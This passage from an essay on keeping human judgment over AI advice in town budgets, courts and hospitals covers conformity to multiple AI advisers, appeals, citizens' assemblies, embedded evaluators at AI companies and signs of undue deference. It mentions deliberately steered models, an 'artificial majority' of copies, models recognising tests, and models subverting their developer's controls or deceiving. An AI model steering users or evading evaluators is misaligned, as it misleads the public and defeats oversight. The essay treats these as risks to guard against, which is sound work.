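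Deciding first also leaves a record. If each councillor writes down, before the draft arrives, what she would spend on roads and the library, anyone can later see how much the draft changed her mind. Otherwise even she may not know whether she agreed with the draft or just adopted it.

Writing a whole budget twice would cancel most of the time savings that justified buying the system. The councillors could instead record their views on the five or six largest choices, and the treasurer could draft one randomly chosen department's budget by hand each year, which would also keep her in practice.

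### Asking several systems

A council could also consult more than one AI. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people through a Japanese website and asked each to make 50 predictions. Depending on their group, participants predicted strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether people who had met at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. They answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five simple AI models, each of which was right 70% of the time.

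With three advisers instead of one, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for incomes and from about 64% to 68% for dating, but did not clearly change for reoffending. Five advisers were not clearly better than one for any subject. When the five split three to two, their advice did not improve people's answers.

The risk is that agreement among the advisers can be hard to resist. This table shows how often people with three advisers kept a right answer when most or all of the advisers were wrong:

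| Subject | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

Much of this conformity was reasonable, because the AIs were usually right when they all agreed. But a single dissenting adviser made people far more willing to stand by a correct answer. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could exploit conformity by running many copies of an AI to create an "artificial majority". A supplier could sell the town three advisers with different names but the same underlying model, and the councillors would probably find their agreement more convincing than one answer.

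### Reasons, appeals and assemblies

A duty to give reasons makes it harder for an AI's advice to turn into authority. If the council had to state which forecasts and priorities led it to close the library, residents could dispute them. Language models weaken this check because the system that drafted the budget can also write the reasons in seconds. The duty is more demanding if a councillor has to defend the reasons under questioning at a public meeting.

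Sorota argues in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* that even perfectly clear reasons would not be enough, because "a decision explained is still a decision imposed" when people cannot challenge it. Sorota also points to the Netherlands, where automated checks on welfare benefits led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families and contributed to the government's resignation in 2021.

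A right of appeal to a human helps only if the human has the time and skill to disagree. Suppose a benefits office makes 20,000 decisions a year with an AI system and 5% of people appeal. At two hours each, the 1,000 appeals would take 2,000 hours, or slightly more than one full-time job. If the office assigns one person to appeals one day a week, she will have about 20 minutes for each and will probably spend much of it reading the system's explanation. She would be a better check if she read the file and reached her own view before seeing the system's recommendation.

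Appeals also miss errors that people have no reason to challenge or don't know about. A company that wins an overpriced contract will not appeal, and neither will a resident who has never heard of the discount rate. A successful appeal may not help anyone else if the ruling is unpublished, as happened with tribunal rulings against Robodebt.

Citizens' assemblies are better suited to questions like the bypass, which affect everyone and depend on values. In an assembly, randomly selected residents hear from experts and interest groups, discuss the question and make a recommendation. Ireland holds them regularly, and Sorota credits them with the referendum that removed a restriction on abortion from the constitution. Assemblies are slow and expensive, so a town could use one for the bypass but not for every line of its budget.

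Sorota hopes that AI will make assemblies cheaper and open them to more people. In 2024, an assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, used AI to record and summarise its discussions. Such summaries can be useful, but whoever controls the system could influence what people outside the room learn about the discussion. An assembly also offers little protection if its members all ask the same chatbot what to think.

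All of these checks need somebody in government who can tell when the system is wrong. Few small towns could afford a specialist, but the supplier's five hundred customers could fund a shared team with $1 million a year if each paid $2,000. The team could compare the towns' budgets and might notice a slant that no single council could see. Keeping the team would be difficult, because cutting it would look like an easy saving in a year when it found nothing.

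### Published rules for AI behaviour

AI companies can publish the rules they want their models to follow. OpenAI began doing this in 2024 with its Model Spec, and the February 2025 version includes a rule against steering users in pursuit of an agenda. Publishing such a rule makes steering riskier, because testers can compare the model's answers with the rule and an engineer ordered to slant the answers can cite it.

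But outsiders can't tell from the document whether the company trained the model to follow it. After the "white genocide" incident, xAI said it would publish Grok's standing instructions, but these can't reveal a slant that comes from training. A developer's rules also don't show what a local supplier or a town manager has added.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside auditors could check whether a company keeps to its rules. Forethought recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, but testing only the finished model may not be enough. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend on how a company supervises and uses its models internally. It also notes that a model may recognise when it is being tested.

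In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions that METR's six staff publish. However, the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

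Redactions do less harm if readers know whether they affect a report's conclusions. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the exceptions noted in the text.

OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out that organisation's terms:

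- Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, and OpenAI must approve each of them.
- They can examine a handful of models and selected internal tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.
- OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Transluce accepts no payment for the work, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research has a team of six and four months for its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of that work essential.

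Critics think the arrangement falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the assessors as credible and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but agreed that the company had not kept Altman's promise.

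*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. An AI company can end a voluntary arrangement with an evaluator, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a harsh report might hurt its sales.

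For the argument about power, what the assessors examine matters more than how much access they have. Apollo is investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls, and Transluce is reviewing tests for deception and manipulation by models. These mostly concern models acting against their developer's wishes. A steered model does what its controller wants, so it could pass many of these tests.

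Still, assessors inside a company could look for steering if their terms let them see the training data and internal messages that outsiders can't. Von Arx's complaint about Slack is particularly relevant because an order to favour the company would be more likely to appear in staff messages than in a test result.

### Independent suppliers

Forethought also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This protects less against shared mistakes than it seems to, because AI companies train their models on much of the same text. Suppose three systems answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer will be wrong about once in 730. If half of each system's errors come from a flaw that all three share, and the rest are independent, a unanimous answer will be wrong about once in 17.

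Using several suppliers is a better defence against steering, because rivals with similar training data would still not share one company's deliberate slant. If the town's supplier made its system recommend renewing the software contract, a competitor would have no reason to do the same, and might even bias its own system the other way to win the contract. The councillors would at least see the disagreement and know which recommendation to examine. But they would have to pay for two systems and find someone able to judge between them.

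### When deferring is the better choice

All these checks have a downside where AI really is better. In diagnosis, some doctors already resist good advice too often. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research finding that experienced radiologists were especially likely to ignore correct AI advice, and that those who ignored it were more likely to misdiagnose. In another study they cite, radiologists in two of three departments stopped using the AI's results because considering them was too burdensome.

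A hospital can check an AI system without asking doctors to defer to it less. Doctors could follow the AI as usual while other radiologists re-read 300 randomly chosen scans a year without seeing its answers. Biopsies or later scans could settle most disagreements. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 300 scans would be enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 2.5 percentage points. The reviewers would miss errors that they and the AI both made, but no patient would lose the benefit of the AI's advice.

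An AI system's tested record often covers different questions from the ones its controller would want to influence. A hospital could reasonably follow an AI's reading of a fracture and still reject its advice on whether to renew the contract with the company that made the AI.

### Signs to watch for

An observer could start by comparing how often officials override a system with how often the system is wrong. A low override rate is ambiguous by itself, because the system may be excellent or the officials may have stopped checking. If a blind review finds that the system is wrong in 5% of cases and officials override it in 1%, they are catching at most a fifth of its errors. If the override rate falls year after year while the error rate stays the same, officials are probably checking less.

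The number of companies that control the underlying models matters as well as the number of suppliers. If five hundred towns buy from ten firms that all build on the same model, that model's developer could influence every town's budget. It also matters whether a town could produce next year's budget if its supplier withdrew the system.

The reasons a council gives for its decisions are the most visible sign that it is making them itself, but they are also the easiest sign to fake now that AI can write them. A resident could test the council's reasons by asking at a public meeting why the budget assumes that fewer people will use the library. If nobody on the council can answer without calling the AI supplier, the supplier may be making the decision.
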